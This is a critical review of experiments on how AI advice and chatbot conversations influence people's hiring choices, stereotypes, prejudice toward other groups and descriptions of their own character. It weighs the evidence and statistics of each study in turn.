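The largest effects come from experiments in which people see an AI's advice while making a choice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people in the United States four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, so anyone who rejected the fifth had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control how biased they were, and based the moderate level of bias on how real language models had ranked such résumés.

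The table gives the results for well-paid, high-status jobs. The right-hand column shows the estimated probability that a participant chose more White candidates than others.

| Type of recommendation | AI favoured White candidates (%) | Participants favoured White candidates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49 |
| Neutral | 50 | 49 |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74 | 75 |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100 | 90 |
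| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26 | 25 |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0 | 9 |

People matched the moderately biased system almost exactly and followed the extreme ones only slightly less closely. Even those who thought the recommendations were poor largely followed them. When the AI favoured only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates than without AI.

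The candidates were equally good by design, so participants could follow the AI's advice without choosing a worse candidate, and doing so saved effort under time pressure. Recruiters might resist the advice more when one applicant is clearly better.

The experiment also shows that people's stated beliefs can differ from their choices. When Wilson and colleagues asked participants how competent they considered each racial group, participants associated White people with much higher status than Black or Hispanic people. Yet without AI, the same participants picked White candidates for high-status jobs about half the time, and their stated beliefs did not help to predict their choices. Presumably, people can also follow a machine's stereotyped advice without believing the stereotype. The researchers could have tested whether the advice changed beliefs, because they randomly assigned participants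 to recommendations that either fitted or contradicted common stereotypes and asked about competence after the hiring task. However, they used the answers only to predict choices and did not compare them between the two groups.

One possible remedy is an implicit association test, which times how quickly people pair, for example, faces of one race with words about high status. Participants who took the test before the hiring task appeared to choose about 13 per cent more candidates who went against the stereotype, and the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that companies could include such tests in their training. None of the direct comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant, so the finding is better grounds for further research than for a training programme.

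Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, first measured people's stereotyping and then measured how much an AI could change it. Their 782 participants looked at photographs of strangers and picked the traits that fitted their first impression. An earlier group had rated each trait on a five-point scale from typically female to typically male. A participant's bias was the average rating of the traits they chose for men minus the average rating of the traits they chose for women.

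People chose somewhat stereotypical traits even without help. In the first two experiments, they then saw new faces, each with two of the six available traits highlighted as supposed AI recommendations. Bias grew among people shown recommendations that fitted the stereotype. It reversed among those shown recommendations that contradicted it, who chose more typically male traits for women than for men. The two groups differed by 2.59 standard deviations, several times the effects in the persuasion experiments. Two further experiments found the same pattern when GPT-3.5 wrote a short description of each person.

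Allan and colleagues also argue that people adopt stereotypical advice more readily than advice that contradicts the stereotype. In their second experiment, participants' bias came to 46 per cent of the AI's when the advice fitted the stereotype, but 29 per cent when it went against it. Some of this difference comes from the measure, because the bias people started with raises the first figure and lowers the second. A starting bias 8.5 per cent as large as the AI's would explain the whole difference. Participants were also particularly reluctant to accept typically female traits for men, but readily accepted typically male traits for women. This may have a similar cause if their stereotypes of men were stronger to begin with.

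The advice stayed on the screen while participants chose, so the effect of 2.59 standard deviations mostly measures how willing people are to take a suggestion about a stranger. Glickman and Sharot show how to separate this compliance from a change in people's own judgment. When their algorithm disagreed with a participant about whether a set of faces looked sad, the participant switched answers about a third of the time, which is also compliance. But they also recorded participants' answers before showing them the algorithm's, and those answers drifted too. Neither the hiring experiment nor the first-impressions experiment had a comparable stage, in which participants judged new people after the advice had stopped.

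### Do readers push back?

People do not accept every biased sentence they read. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026), 122 Spanish speakers rated statements about men and women from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Half of the statements in the main questionnaires came from Google's autocomplete, such as "Men suppress their feelings". The researchers wrote the other half to describe well-established facts, such as "Women tend to hold fewer positions of power". The typical rating was 3 for the autocomplete statements and 4 for the factual ones.

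Telling participants that AI had produced some of the statements did not significantly change how much they agreed with them. This was a weak test of labelling, because participants did not know which statements came from AI. Still, it provides no evidence that a general notice would make readers more wary.

The lower ratings for biased statements are encouraging, but a 3 is the middle of the scale, so the typical reader neither accepted nor rejected them. Some of the difference may also come from the wording. "Men suppress their feelings" is an unqualified generalization, whereas "women tend to hold fewer positions of power" is qualified and easier to agree with. Serrano and colleagues acknowledge that features of the statements, such as length or word choice, may explain part of what they observed. Because they compared different statements, they also could not tell whether reading any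 of them changed a belief, such as whether a reader who gave "men suppress their feelings" a 3 would have given it a 2 the day before.

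## Can a chatbot correct stereotypes and reduce hostility?

If a chatbot can make some users believe a stereotype more by endorsing it, it might make them believe it less by contradicting it. Researchers have tried this in two main ways: having a chatbot play a typical member of a group the user dislikes, and having it argue openly against a hostile belief or for the group's rights. Both methods usually change some of people's answers immediately. Feelings change less reliably than beliefs, and when researchers have asked again a week later, most of the added warmth toward the group has gone.

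### A stand-in for the other party

Hundreds of studies suggest that contact between members of different groups reduces prejudice, although psychologists debate how strong the evidence is. Many Americans avoid such contact with supporters of the other party. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) tested a substitute called synthetic contact, in which a person talks with a chatbot that represents a typical member of the other group. The five preregistered studies included 3,960 Democrats and Republicans.

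The first study measured how much people wanted to avoid the conversation. Its 608 participants chose repeatedly between talking about immigration for three minutes with the other side and reflecting on their own death for some number of minutes. The researchers adjusted that number after each choice until the two options seemed equally unpleasant. Participants then had to do whatever they had chosen last. On average, three minutes with a real opponent seemed as bad as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death, compared with 5.06 minutes for a bot. The medians were much closer, at 3.38 and 3.00 minutes. Most people therefore hardly cared which partner they got, and a minority with a strong aversion to human opponents produced most of the difference in the averages.

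In the second study, 500 people guessed how a typical supporter of the other party would answer six questions about the environment, such as whether it matters to them that the products they use are harmless. These guesses are called second-order beliefs. Participants then spent ten minutes learning from a bot based on GPT-4o what the other party thinks about environmental policy, and guessed again. Their new guesses were 0.39 points closer to the truth on a five-point scale, and their warmth towards the other party rose by 4.3 points on the feeling thermometer. Because the study had no comparison group, some of the improvement could be a demand effect, where participants change their answers because they guess what the researchers want.

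### How an inaccurate guide can help

The bots did not closely resemble the people they represented. Lira Luttges and colleagues asked each bot the same six questions and compared its average answer with the averages for real partisans. Higher numbers mean more concern for the environment.

| Party | Real members' average | Other party's average guess | Bot's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 3.73 | 2.16 | 3.08 |
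| Democrats | 4.15 | 3.96 | 4.58 |

Real Democrats and Republicans were 0.42 points apart on buying green products, but the two bots were 1.5 points apart, which fits other evidence that models exaggerate differences between groups. Even so, the Republican bot was only 0.65 points below the real Republican average, whereas Democrats' guess was 1.57 points below it. Democrats thought the average Republican was against buying green products, when the average Republican was mildly in favour.

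Suppose a user moves a fraction w of the way from their own guess to the bot's position:

new guess = old guess + w × (bot's position − old guess)

If w is two-thirds, the average Democrat moves from 2.16 to 2.77. This cuts the error from 1.57 points to 0.96, though 2.77 is still well below the true value of 3.73. Any move towards the bot's answer reduces this Democrat's error, because the bot's answer is closer to the truth than the Democrat's.

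The same bot would mislead a Democrat who knows Republicans better. Someone who starts at 3.60 is only 0.13 points from the truth, but moving two-thirds of the way to the bot's estimate takes them to 3.25, which is 0.48 points off. Anyone who starts between the bot's estimate (3.08) and the true value (3.73) gets further from the truth the more they trust the bot.

Whether the average Republican's guess about Democrats would improve depends on how far they move towards the Democratic bot's answer. Their guess was 0.19 points too low, and the bot's answer was 0.43 points too high. Moving slightly towards it would make the guess more accurate, but moving two-thirds of the way would take the guess to 4.37, which is 0.22 points too high and slightly less accurate than the original.

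Republicans' guesses nevertheless became a little more accurate. Individual guesses were off by an average of 0.70 points before the conversation and 0.54 points after it. The bot's error was 0.43 points, which was smaller than a typical Republican's error but larger than the error in the Republicans' average guess. The average guess was closer than most individual guesses because guesses that were too high offset guesses that were too low.

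The calculation assumes that the bot expressed the same views in conversation as in its answers to the six questions, which participants never saw. The researchers used a language model to classify the bots' messages, and it labelled only 1.5 per cent of them as confirming a stereotype of the party. The Republican portrayed to participants may therefore have been more moderate than the figure of 3.08 suggests.

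### Warmer feelings, and what remains after a week

In the third study, which had comparison groups, 679 Democrats spent ten minutes talking with a Republican bot about environmental policy, arguing with a bot about whether cats or dogs are better, or playing Space Invaders. Those who had talked with the Republican bot then gave Republicans an average of 29.2 out of 100 on the feeling thermometer, compared with 17.0 after the argument about pets and 17.1 after the game. The difference between the two chatbot groups is 0.58 standard deviations. Talking with a chatbot didn't make participants warmer towards Republicans unless the conversation had something to do with Republicans.

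The true effect may be smaller than 12 points. Democrats in the second study warmed by only about 5 points after an equally long conversation. The third study also excluded people who, for example, kept switching to other browser tabs, which left 198 people in the Republican-bot group and 244 and 237 in the others. If the exclusions removed more people from the Republican-bot group, they may have removed some who found the conversation boring or annoying.

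In the fourth study, Lira Luttges and colleagues tested whether synthetic contact makes people more willing to meet real opponents. They had 1,069 Democrats and Republicans talk for five minutes with either a bot that represented the other party and discussed immigration or the bot that argued about pets. Participants then had to choose between talking with a real supporter of the other party and reflecting on death, each for three minutes. Of those who had talked with the political bot, 67 per cent chose the conversation, compared with 61 per cent of the others. The difference was statistically significant, but the confidence interval includes very small effects. The choice is also an imperfect measure of goodwill, because someone can agree to meet an opponent in order to argue.

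The fifth study tested whether the warmth lasts. Another 1,104 Democrats talked for five minutes with the Republican bot or the pet bot, and the Republican bot raised warmth by 9.75 points (0.46 standard deviations). When 924 of them rated Republicans again a week later, the difference was 1.03 points (0.05 standard deviations), about a tenth of the original effect. The confidence interval ran from −0.41 to 2.47 points, so it is possible that none of the effect remained.

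Two further analyses were more favourable. By the second survey, many people rated Republicans at or near zero, which makes averages a poor summary. When the researchers compared people's ranks instead of their scores, they found a small but significant effect, about a fifth of the immediate one. They also combined the fifth study with a one-week follow-up to the third, for a total of 1,467 people, and found an effect of 0.12 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.23), or only about 2.5 points on the thermometer. This pooled analysis was exploratory, as they had not committed to it in advance, and it did not adjust for how warm people felt before the conversation. Without that adjustment, the fifth study's own effect is 0.11 instead of 0.05, so much of the apparent improvement comes from the change of method.

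The remaining warmth seemed to be concentrated among the strongest partisans, the people such a tool most needs to reach. However, the researchers' planned test for this pattern was not significant.

In four of the five studies, participants had a single conversation after researchers asked them to learn what the other side thinks. People who open a chatbot to collect arguments against the other party might react differently. It is also unknown whether the effect would build up with weekly conversations.

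### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

The belief that a secretive Jewish group controls the world's governments is both a factual claim that evidence can contradict and a hostile stereotype, so correcting it might reduce prejudice. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, tested this in January 2025 with 1,224 Americans who thought that at least one of six such theories was more likely true than false. Some participants had a debunking conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which followed much the same method as the original conspiracy experiments by team members Costello, Pennycook and Rand. One comparison group chatted with Claude about working from home. Another had the same chat and then read that an AI had identified their belief as a conspiracy theory and that conspiracy theories are dangerous.

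Belief fell by 13.1 points more after the debunking conversation than after the chat about working from home. This is close to the result for other conspiracy theories, so antisemitic theories do not seem harder to correct with counterevidence, despite their centuries of history and links to people's identities. Belief also fell by 9.3 points more than it did among people who read the warning. Those people could also tell what the researchers wanted to hear, so a demand effect probably explains little of the change.

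The effect on feelings was much weaker. Across all participants, the debunking conversation raised favourability towards Jews by 0.95 points out of 100 (confidence interval −0.59 to 2.49). One likely reason is that most participants believed a conspiracy theory about Jews but did not report disliking them, so there was less dislike to reduce. Only 266 of the 1,224 had rated Jews below 50 at the start. Among those 266, favourability rose by 7.3 points (interval 3.5 to 11.2). The researchers had planned to check whether the effect depended on initial feelings, so this result is more credible than one from a subgroup chosen after the fact, but it is based on few people.

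Rabb and colleagues questioned 896 of the participants again about five weeks later. They estimate that about half of the immediate change remained, both in belief and in the feelings of people who had viewed Jews unfavourably. They based this estimate on how well the immediate change in a person's rating predicted the change over the whole period. This method is more precise than comparing the randomly assigned groups but less reliable, because people's ratings can change for reasons other than the conversation. When the researchers compared the groups, they still found an effect on belief but no significant effect on feelings, even among people who had started out unfavourable.

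The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, supported the research and published the report, which describes the researchers as independent. The ADL's role is not a reason to distrust the data, because the experiment was preregistered and the report includes the null result for feelings. The ADL's press release, *Experimental AI Chatbots Significantly Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (2025), is more selective. It mentions a 25 per cent rise in favourability among participants who initially held unfavourable views, but not the lack of an overall effect. The 25 per cent is the same 7.3 points, expressed as a share of a starting rating of about 29.

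### Transgender people and immigrants

Campaigners have had some success reducing prejudice with deep canvassing, in which trained people listen without judging, exchange personal stories and invite others to reflect on their values. In one field experiment, doorstep conversations of this kind reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could do something similar at much lower cost.

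The researchers gave 2,877 Americans a questionnaire about the moral values that matter most to them, such as fairness, loyalty and purity. GPT-4o then talked with half of them for about six exchanges, with instructions to argue for transgender rights in terms of each person's own values. The other half had no conversation. Immediately afterwards, warmth towards transgender people was 4 to 5 points higher in the chatbot group, depending on the analysis. Support for equal rights was about 0.1 standard deviations higher, and willingness to act, for example by signing a petition, was about 0.25 higher.

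The groups were no longer fully comparable by then, because 12 per cent of the chatbot group had dropped out, compared with 1.5 per cent of the other group. If people who disliked transgender rights were the most likely to quit, the chatbot would seem more effective than it was. The results held up after the usual statistical corrections. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about who had left, only the effect on willingness to act was still above zero.

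A week later, Crabtree and colleagues could reach only 1,155 of the participants, and the effects were no longer statistically significant. In one of their most careful analyses, the effect on warmth fell from 3.9 points to 1.7, and the effect on willingness to act fell from 0.23 standard deviations to 0.04. The effect on support for equal rights stayed at 0.09 and lost significance only because the sample was smaller. Opinions about rights may therefore have lasted better than feelings or intentions, but the sample is too small to be sure.

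Because half of the participants had no conversation, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from what the chatbot said about transgender people. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues used a stricter comparison and found a smaller effect. They assigned 1,108 Americans to an AI-led conversation about immigration or an equally structured one about smartphones. Immediately afterwards, prejudice toward undocumented immigrants was 0.12 standard deviations lower in the group that discussed immigration, and support for policies that favour immigrants was higher.

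Another way to reduce hostility is to change whom people think of as "us". Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026), in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, had 658 White Americans with no Latin American background exchange five rounds of messages with GPT-4o about immigrants from Latin America. The chatbot presented the immigrants as fellow Americans, as both Latin American and American, or as culturally separate. A comparison group talked about technology in daily life instead.

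Both versions that stressed a shared American identity made participants less likely to see the immigrants as a separate group. Participants in both were also more willing to act on immigrants' behalf. But Jeboda and colleagues found no significant direct effect on what participants did, or on whether they thought diversity was good for the country. A statistical model linked the shared-identity conversations to willingness to act through the change in how people categorised immigrants. As in the studies of lifelike chatbots, the second half of that link, between categorisation and willingness to act, is only a correlation. People who already wanted to help may have been more willing to accept that immigrants are Americans too.

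It is easy to express willingness to help in a survey, so the lack of an effect on behaviour matters more than the rise in good intentions. Participants' choice of a real conversation with an opponent in the fourth synthetic-contact study is better evidence that a chatbot can affect what people do. However, talking to an opponent for three minutes takes little effort and doesn't involve giving anything up.

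### Answering a stereotype in a sentence or two

These conversations all lasted several minutes. A brief correction is easier to build into a product, and in *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact*, Kiritchenko, Kerkhof and colleagues tested whether it has any effect. They showed 1,247 Americans ten short exchanges written like social media posts. For most participants, five began with a stereotype, such as the claim that women are bad at science.

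For each stereotype, ChatGPT had written two kinds of reply, which researchers call counter-stereotypes. One kind gave a contrary fact, for example that women earn about half of all science and engineering bachelor's degrees. The other pointed out that some people in every group have the trait. One reply of the second kind described driving ability as "unique to each individual", which is close to an individuation hedge. Other participants saw the stereotypes with neutral replies or saw no stereotypes.

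Neither kind of counter-stereotype significantly changed bias overall, whether measured by agreement with sexist statements or by an implicit association test that paired women and men with family and careers. Participants nevertheless rated the replies at 63 or 64 out of 100 for how well they challenged stereotypes. Many earlier studies collected only such ratings, so the counter-stereotypes that scored highest in them may not reduce bias.

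Among participants over 35, those who had read the contrary facts showed less implicit bias than those who had read no stereotypes. Among younger women, the same facts seemed to increase it. Kiritchenko and colleagues conclude that corrections should suit the audience. But they compared many combinations of age, sex and reply, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The result for younger women had a p-value of 0.09, which most researchers would not count as significant.

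The experiment also gave the replies little chance to change participants' scores. Participants read only five replies, and their average agreement with the sexist statements was already 17 out of 100. The implicit test concerned careers and family, whereas most of the replies were about science, driving, assertiveness or emotional stability. Participants also read replies to a stranger's claim rather than answers to their own questions. The study gives good reason to doubt that a line or two of correction does much, but it can't rule out an effect on someone who sincerely asks a chatbot whether women are bad at science.

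### Information or warmth?

Contact between groups seems to reduce prejudice more through emotion than through knowledge. Lira Luttges and colleagues cite a review of more than 500 results, which found that contact works mainly by lowering anxiety and increasing empathy. They also cite an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans talked to each other. Participants disliked the other party less after describing their perfect day, but not after debating their disagreements.

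Lira Luttges and colleagues think synthetic contact works differently, mainly by giving people information that contradicts their stereotypes. They suggest that people can discuss politics with a bot without feeling judged, because it cannot think badly of anyone. To support their explanation, they had a language model rate all 4,012 conversations from four of the studies. The political bots scored 2.83 out of 5 for contradicting stereotypes, compared with 1.33 for the bots that argued about pets. The differences in empathy and friendliness were much smaller.

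That comparison was exploratory, and the scoring method weakens it. On the measure of how much a conversation contradicted stereotypes, the instructions gave the lowest score, 1, to any conversation that represented no social group. A bot that talked about cats could therefore hardly score above 1, whatever the reason for people's warmer feelings. The pet bots scored slightly higher on the other measure of information, which was how specific the bots' statements were.

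In the third study, the Republican bot was about as friendly as the pet bot and slightly less empathetic, yet it made Democrats 12 points warmer towards Republicans. A pleasant tone therefore can't explain why the two bots had different effects. The later studies are less informative on this point because the researchers had rewritten the instructions, telling the political bot to be warm and funny, to stress shared values and to admit where its own side goes wrong. Its extra friendliness could have contributed to the results.

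Something besides corrected beliefs about the environment must have contributed to the warming in the second study. Republicans warmed by about 3.5 points even though their beliefs about Democrats hardly changed, and there was no correlation between the two changes. Democrats whose beliefs improved more also tended to warm more, but the correlation was modest (0.22). Other possible explanations are the experience of a civil conversation, other things the bot said or a demand effect.

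*GroupEnvoy* (Hata, Chujo and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the effect of the information from the effect of the conversation. Japanese students working on a shared task received the recorded views of Chinese students in Japan, either from a chatbot that spoke for the Chinese students or in a document. Both groups improved on most measures, and the chatbot had no significant advantage over the document. However, its estimated advantages in reducing anxiety and helping students take the other side's perspective were fairly large, so a bigger experiment might well confirm them. Some participants found it hard to picture individual people behind a chatbot that spoke for the whole group.

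*From Interaction to Attitude* (Song, Jamieson and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-week experiment on mental illness with broadly similar results. It tested three chatbots that told stories about "their" own depression. One only gave users information about mental illness, another worked with them on a task about the same material, and the third worked with them on unrelated scientific topics. Users found a cooperative chatbot more likeable and competent than the one that only informed them, and felt more empathy while talking with it, though the mismatch between a depressed character and an unrelated science task put some users off. Stigma, meaning negative attitudes towards people with mental illness, fell overall with all three designs. But no group went without a chatbot, so some of the fall might have happened anyway.

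The dialogues about antisemitism are the best evidence that facts can improve feelings towards a group without any attempt to build empathy. The researchers told Claude to focus on facts and not to flatter or scold, and people who disliked Jews still warmed towards them, at least briefly. However, the researchers did not test an empathetic version, which might have done better or worse.

Crabtree and colleagues looked instead at whether the chatbot appealed to each person's own values, and found that warmth rose more among people whose conversations matched their values more closely. This analysis was also exploratory, and the match was not random. GPT-4o relied mainly on fairness in about nine out of ten conversations, whatever information it had about the person, so people who already cared about fairness were more likely to get a close match. The researchers adjusted for this, but a comparison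 with a generic message would have been a much better test.

Listening alone may not be enough to change people's attitudes. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* included a chatbot that used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws out people's own reasons for changing. It had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration, while the other kinds of AI persuasion in the experiments, including a single generic message, generally moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. This fits the idea that people need to hear something new, though the experiment measured opinions on immigration policy, not feelings towards immigrants.

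## Does talking with a chatbot change how users describe their own character?

People who talk with a chatbot about their own lives may describe themselves a little differently afterward, even if it never comments on their character. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that after a few minutes with GPT-4o, people's ratings of their own traits were slightly closer to the ratings the model gave itself. Much of this shift may have been unrelated to the model's personality.

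### Conversations between people

The experiment builds on research about human conversation. In *Self-views converge during enjoyable conversations* (2024), the psychologist Christopher Welker and colleagues put people in groups of four, in which everyone talked with everyone else, and had them rate their own traits before and after. Partners' self-ratings tended to become more alike, and the more they converged, the more the partners enjoyed the conversation and wanted to talk again. One proposed explanation is that people use what they know about themselves to work out what someone else is like, and blur the two in the process.

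Users might not shift towards a chatbot's personality, since many regard it as a tool without one. If they do, the consequences could be wider than with human partners, who change each other in many different directions, because millions of users of the same chatbot would all move towards one profile.

### An experiment with GPT-4o

Li and colleagues recruited 110 American adults, 92 of whom completed the study. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 per cent to rate how well 20 traits described them. Twelve were desirable, such as "cheerful" and "loyal", and eight undesirable, such as "cranky" and "stingy". Participants then exchanged text messages with GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes. The researchers randomly gave half of them a list of personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, and the other half impersonal ones, such as why cats are so popular on the internet. After the chat,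 participants rated themselves again.

The researchers didn't give GPT-4o any particular personality. They had it complete the same questionnaire 100 times and used its average answers as its profile. They then measured how far each user was from that profile:

distance = |u₁ − c₁| + |u₂ − c₂| + … + |u₂₀ − c₂₀|

Here u is the user's rating of a trait and c is the chatbot's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Alignment is the distance between u and c before the conversation minus the distance afterwards. GPT-4o rated itself at about 0.80 for "enthusiastic", so a user whose rating of herself on that trait rises from 0.60 to 0.65 adds 0.05 to her alignment.

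The average alignment was 0.25, or about 1.3 percentage points per trait. The distance fell from 4.19 to 3.83 (1.8 points per trait) in the group with personal topics and from 4.55 to 4.38 (0.8 points per trait) in the group with impersonal topics.

Li and colleagues report a standardised effect of 0.51 for all participants. They calculated it by dividing the average change by the standard deviation of the changes, so its similarity in size to the effects of deliberate persuasion may be misleading. When they divided by the spread of people's scores instead, the effect was 0.22 for personal topics and 0.09 for impersonal ones.

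Longer conversations were associated with more alignment, but the correlation was 0.25, so length accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in alignment. Participants could stop after five minutes, so those who liked the chatbot may have both talked longer and aligned more.

Li and colleagues tested whether users had become more alike by comparing every pair of the 46 people who had discussed personal topics. The average distance between two people fell by about 5 per cent, from 5.32 to 5.07. Their result is less certain than it looks because they treated the 1,035 pairs as independent in their significance test, although each person appears in 45 of them. They also don't report the same comparison for people who discussed impersonal topics, who may have become more alike too.

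Most users in the personal group (33 of 46) said that their view of themselves had stayed the same. Only 13 of the 1,919 conversation turns mentioned any of the listed traits, so the chatbot can't have changed many ratings by telling users what they were like.

### Convergence without a conversation

People's ratings can become more alike even if they never talk to anyone. Suppose a woman consistently thinks she is 80 per cent cheerful, which is close to the chatbot's figure. The first time she rates herself, she sets the slider carelessly and is 10 points off. The second time, she knows the questionnaire and is only 5 points off. Her rating has moved 5 points closer to the chatbot's, but she hasn't changed her mind.

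Izuma and Kakinuma (2025), in *Not only self-views but also any ratings converge without conversations*, showed that this problem affects the research on human partners. In a simulation, they kept everyone's true self-view fixed and added random error to the ratings. Pairs converged whenever the error shrank between the first and second ratings and the partners' ratings were positively correlated, as they usually are because most people rate themselves highly on good traits. Izuma and Kakinuma then had real participants rate 60 traits repeatedly, with about ten minutes of arithmetic in between and no contact with anyone. The self-ratings converged, and so did other participants' ratings of how good or bad each trait was, which don't concern the self.

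Welker, Wheatley and Meyer (2025) responded in *Reply to Izuma and Kakinuma* with a new comparison group of 64 people who rated themselves twice, at least a day apart, without an arranged conversation. Their ratings also converged, but less than those of people who had talked. The difference was 0.28 standard deviations after one conversation and 0.54 across all of them. So conversation between people probably has its own effect, though part of the original result came from rating the same traits twice.

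Li and colleagues had no comparison group that skipped the conversation. Their participants' ratings moved by about 8 points per trait, in either direction, between the two questionnaires, so a net movement of 1.3 points towards the chatbot is small compared with the ordinary variation in people's answers.

### What the comparison between topics rules out

Both of Li and colleagues' groups rated themselves twice on the same scale, so any convergence caused by repetition alone should be about equal in the two. The same is true of regression to the mean, the tendency of people who give an unusually high or low rating to give a more ordinary one next time. If alignment really was greater after personal conversations, neither effect can explain the difference, which is about 1 percentage point per trait (1.8 versus 0.8).

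The evidence for that difference is fragile. Li and colleagues report a p-value of 0.026 after adjusting for the number of turns in each conversation, a number the topic could have affected. Without the adjustment, the published averages imply a p-value of about 0.06. The researchers also say that alignment did not occur with impersonal topics, because the change in that group was not significant. But the change would have been just significant without their strict correction for multiple comparisons, so the impersonal group probably moved somewhat as well.

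The comparison doesn't rule out a general drift towards desirable traits. GPT-4o described itself as an almost ideal companion, with average ratings of 74 per cent for the good traits and 12 per cent for the bad ones, so users who begin to describe themselves more favourably, for whatever reason, will usually move closer to its profile. Across both groups, users' ratings of their faults fell by an average of 3.8 points, while their ratings of their good traits rose by only 1.1.

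Only four traits can help distinguish between the two explanations, because on these the average user's initial rating was clearly more favourable than GPT-4o's. A drift towards desirable traits should raise users' ratings on these four, while alignment with the chatbot should lower them. The table lists them after two traits on which both explanations predict the same change.

| Trait | GPT-4o (%) | Users before (%) | Users after (%) |
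|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | 79.7 | 60.6 | 65.7 |
| Cranky | 13.3 | 32.3 | 26.1 |
| Generous | 65.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 |
| Organized | 68.1 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Affectionate | 65.6 | 69.5 | 68.7 |
| Loyal | 81.4 | 85.3 | 83.3 |

Two of the four ratings rose slightly and two fell, and only "loyal" moved by more than a point. These changes don't help decide between the explanations.

Discussing personal topics, such as an accomplishment they were proud of, their most treasured memory and what they valued in a friendship, could easily have led users to describe themselves more favourably. The chatbot may also have responded with general praise. To separate these influences from the effect of the chatbot's personality, researchers could have some people answer the same questions in a diary and others discuss them with a chatbot instructed to be cranky and disorganised. If users of that chatbot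 then described themselves as crankier, the evidence for alignment would be much stronger.

It is also unclear whether GPT-4o's questionnaire measures a personality at all. In people, agreeableness predicts a tendency to flatter, but *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that links like this between self-reported traits and behaviour were weak or absent in models. Li and colleagues report that users' average ratings of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with its ratings of itself. But in their published averages, users' ratings of themselves before the conversation already correlated with the chatbot's self-ratings at about 0.93. Nearly everyone rates good traits high and bad traits low, so a high correlation is weak evidence that users had recognised this particular chatbot's character.

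Demand effects are also possible. Someone who rates their character, talks about their life and then sees the same questionnaire again may guess that the researchers expect a change, while someone who has been talking about cats has less reason to think so. *When and Why the Self-Concept Changes in Response to Self-Relevant Feedback* (Brotzeller, 2026) reports two experiments in which 957 people rated themselves before and after receiving feedback. Some participants learned that the researchers expected their self-ratings to change, and others learned the opposite. Brotzeller concludes that demand effects mattered under specific conditions but do not fully explain why self-ratings change after feedback. This makes it less likely that demand explains the whole effect in Li and colleagues' experiment, but that effect is so small that even a slight wish to please could produce it.

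### A shift that faded by the next task

A better-controlled experiment found a change in a related kind of self-description that faded quickly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice for strangers facing three dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner wants to stay. After each dilemma, participants read short descriptions of what various people value and rated how much each was "like me". For the second dilemma only, 150 participants first discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 read a fixed text by the same models. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending a decision.

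After the conversations, people gave more weight to personal values, especially success and status, relative to social ones such as tradition and concern for others. They shifted by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot, compared with people who had only read the text. By the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference was close to zero. Most participants finished the session in about half an hour.

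Rahman and colleagues found no sign that users' values had become more alike, although users of all three chatbots had shifted in the same direction. With 50 people per group, the researchers could have missed a modest convergence. But a shared shift doesn't by itself make people more similar, since if everyone becomes slightly more ambitious, the differences between them can stay the same.

Values are not the same as traits, so the effect Li and colleagues found could be more durable. They did not test this, because they measured participants only once after the conversation. They regard the alignment as a short-term state.

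### When feedback contradicts a self-image

A chatbot can also tell users directly that they are more patient, or less talented, than they thought. Brotzeller's other experiments show how people respond to this kind of feedback, though participants received test scores rather than a chatbot's opinion.

In one study, 373 people rated their spatial ability, took a test of it and received invented scores about 5 or 20 percentage points above or below their own ratings. On a nine-point scale, people revised their self-ratings about 0.36 points more after large discrepancies than after small ones, and about 0.3 points more after disappointing feedback than after pleasant feedback. Brotzeller found the same pattern when 376 people received their real scores on a test of recognising emotions from photographs of eyes.

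Most earlier studies found the reverse, that people learn more about themselves from good news. Brotzeller tested one possible reason for the conflict, that bad news is useful when an ability can improve but only threatening when it can't. In an experiment with 459 people, some read that the ability to recognise emotions can improve and others read that it can't. What they read made no detectable difference to the bias, so it's hard to predict whether a chatbot's criticism would change a user's self-concept more than its compliments would.

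Reflecting on feedback seems to affect how much people change their self-ratings. In five studies with 2,422 people, those who said they had thought more about their feedback also changed their ratings more. Brotzeller and two colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,149 people, prompting some to reflect and giving others a demanding task that left little chance for reflection. Those prompted to reflect changed their self-ratings more, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the prompts and how much from the distraction. If the prompts contributed, a chatbot that asks "Does that sound like you?" after an assessment might change the user's self-concept more than one that moves on.

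People can think carefully about feedback without changing their self-concept. A student who gets a bad mark may decide to work harder or conclude that the test was unfair. A user who dislikes a chatbot's judgment can dismiss it especially easily, since it is based on only a few messages and may well be wrong.

### When an AI describes the user

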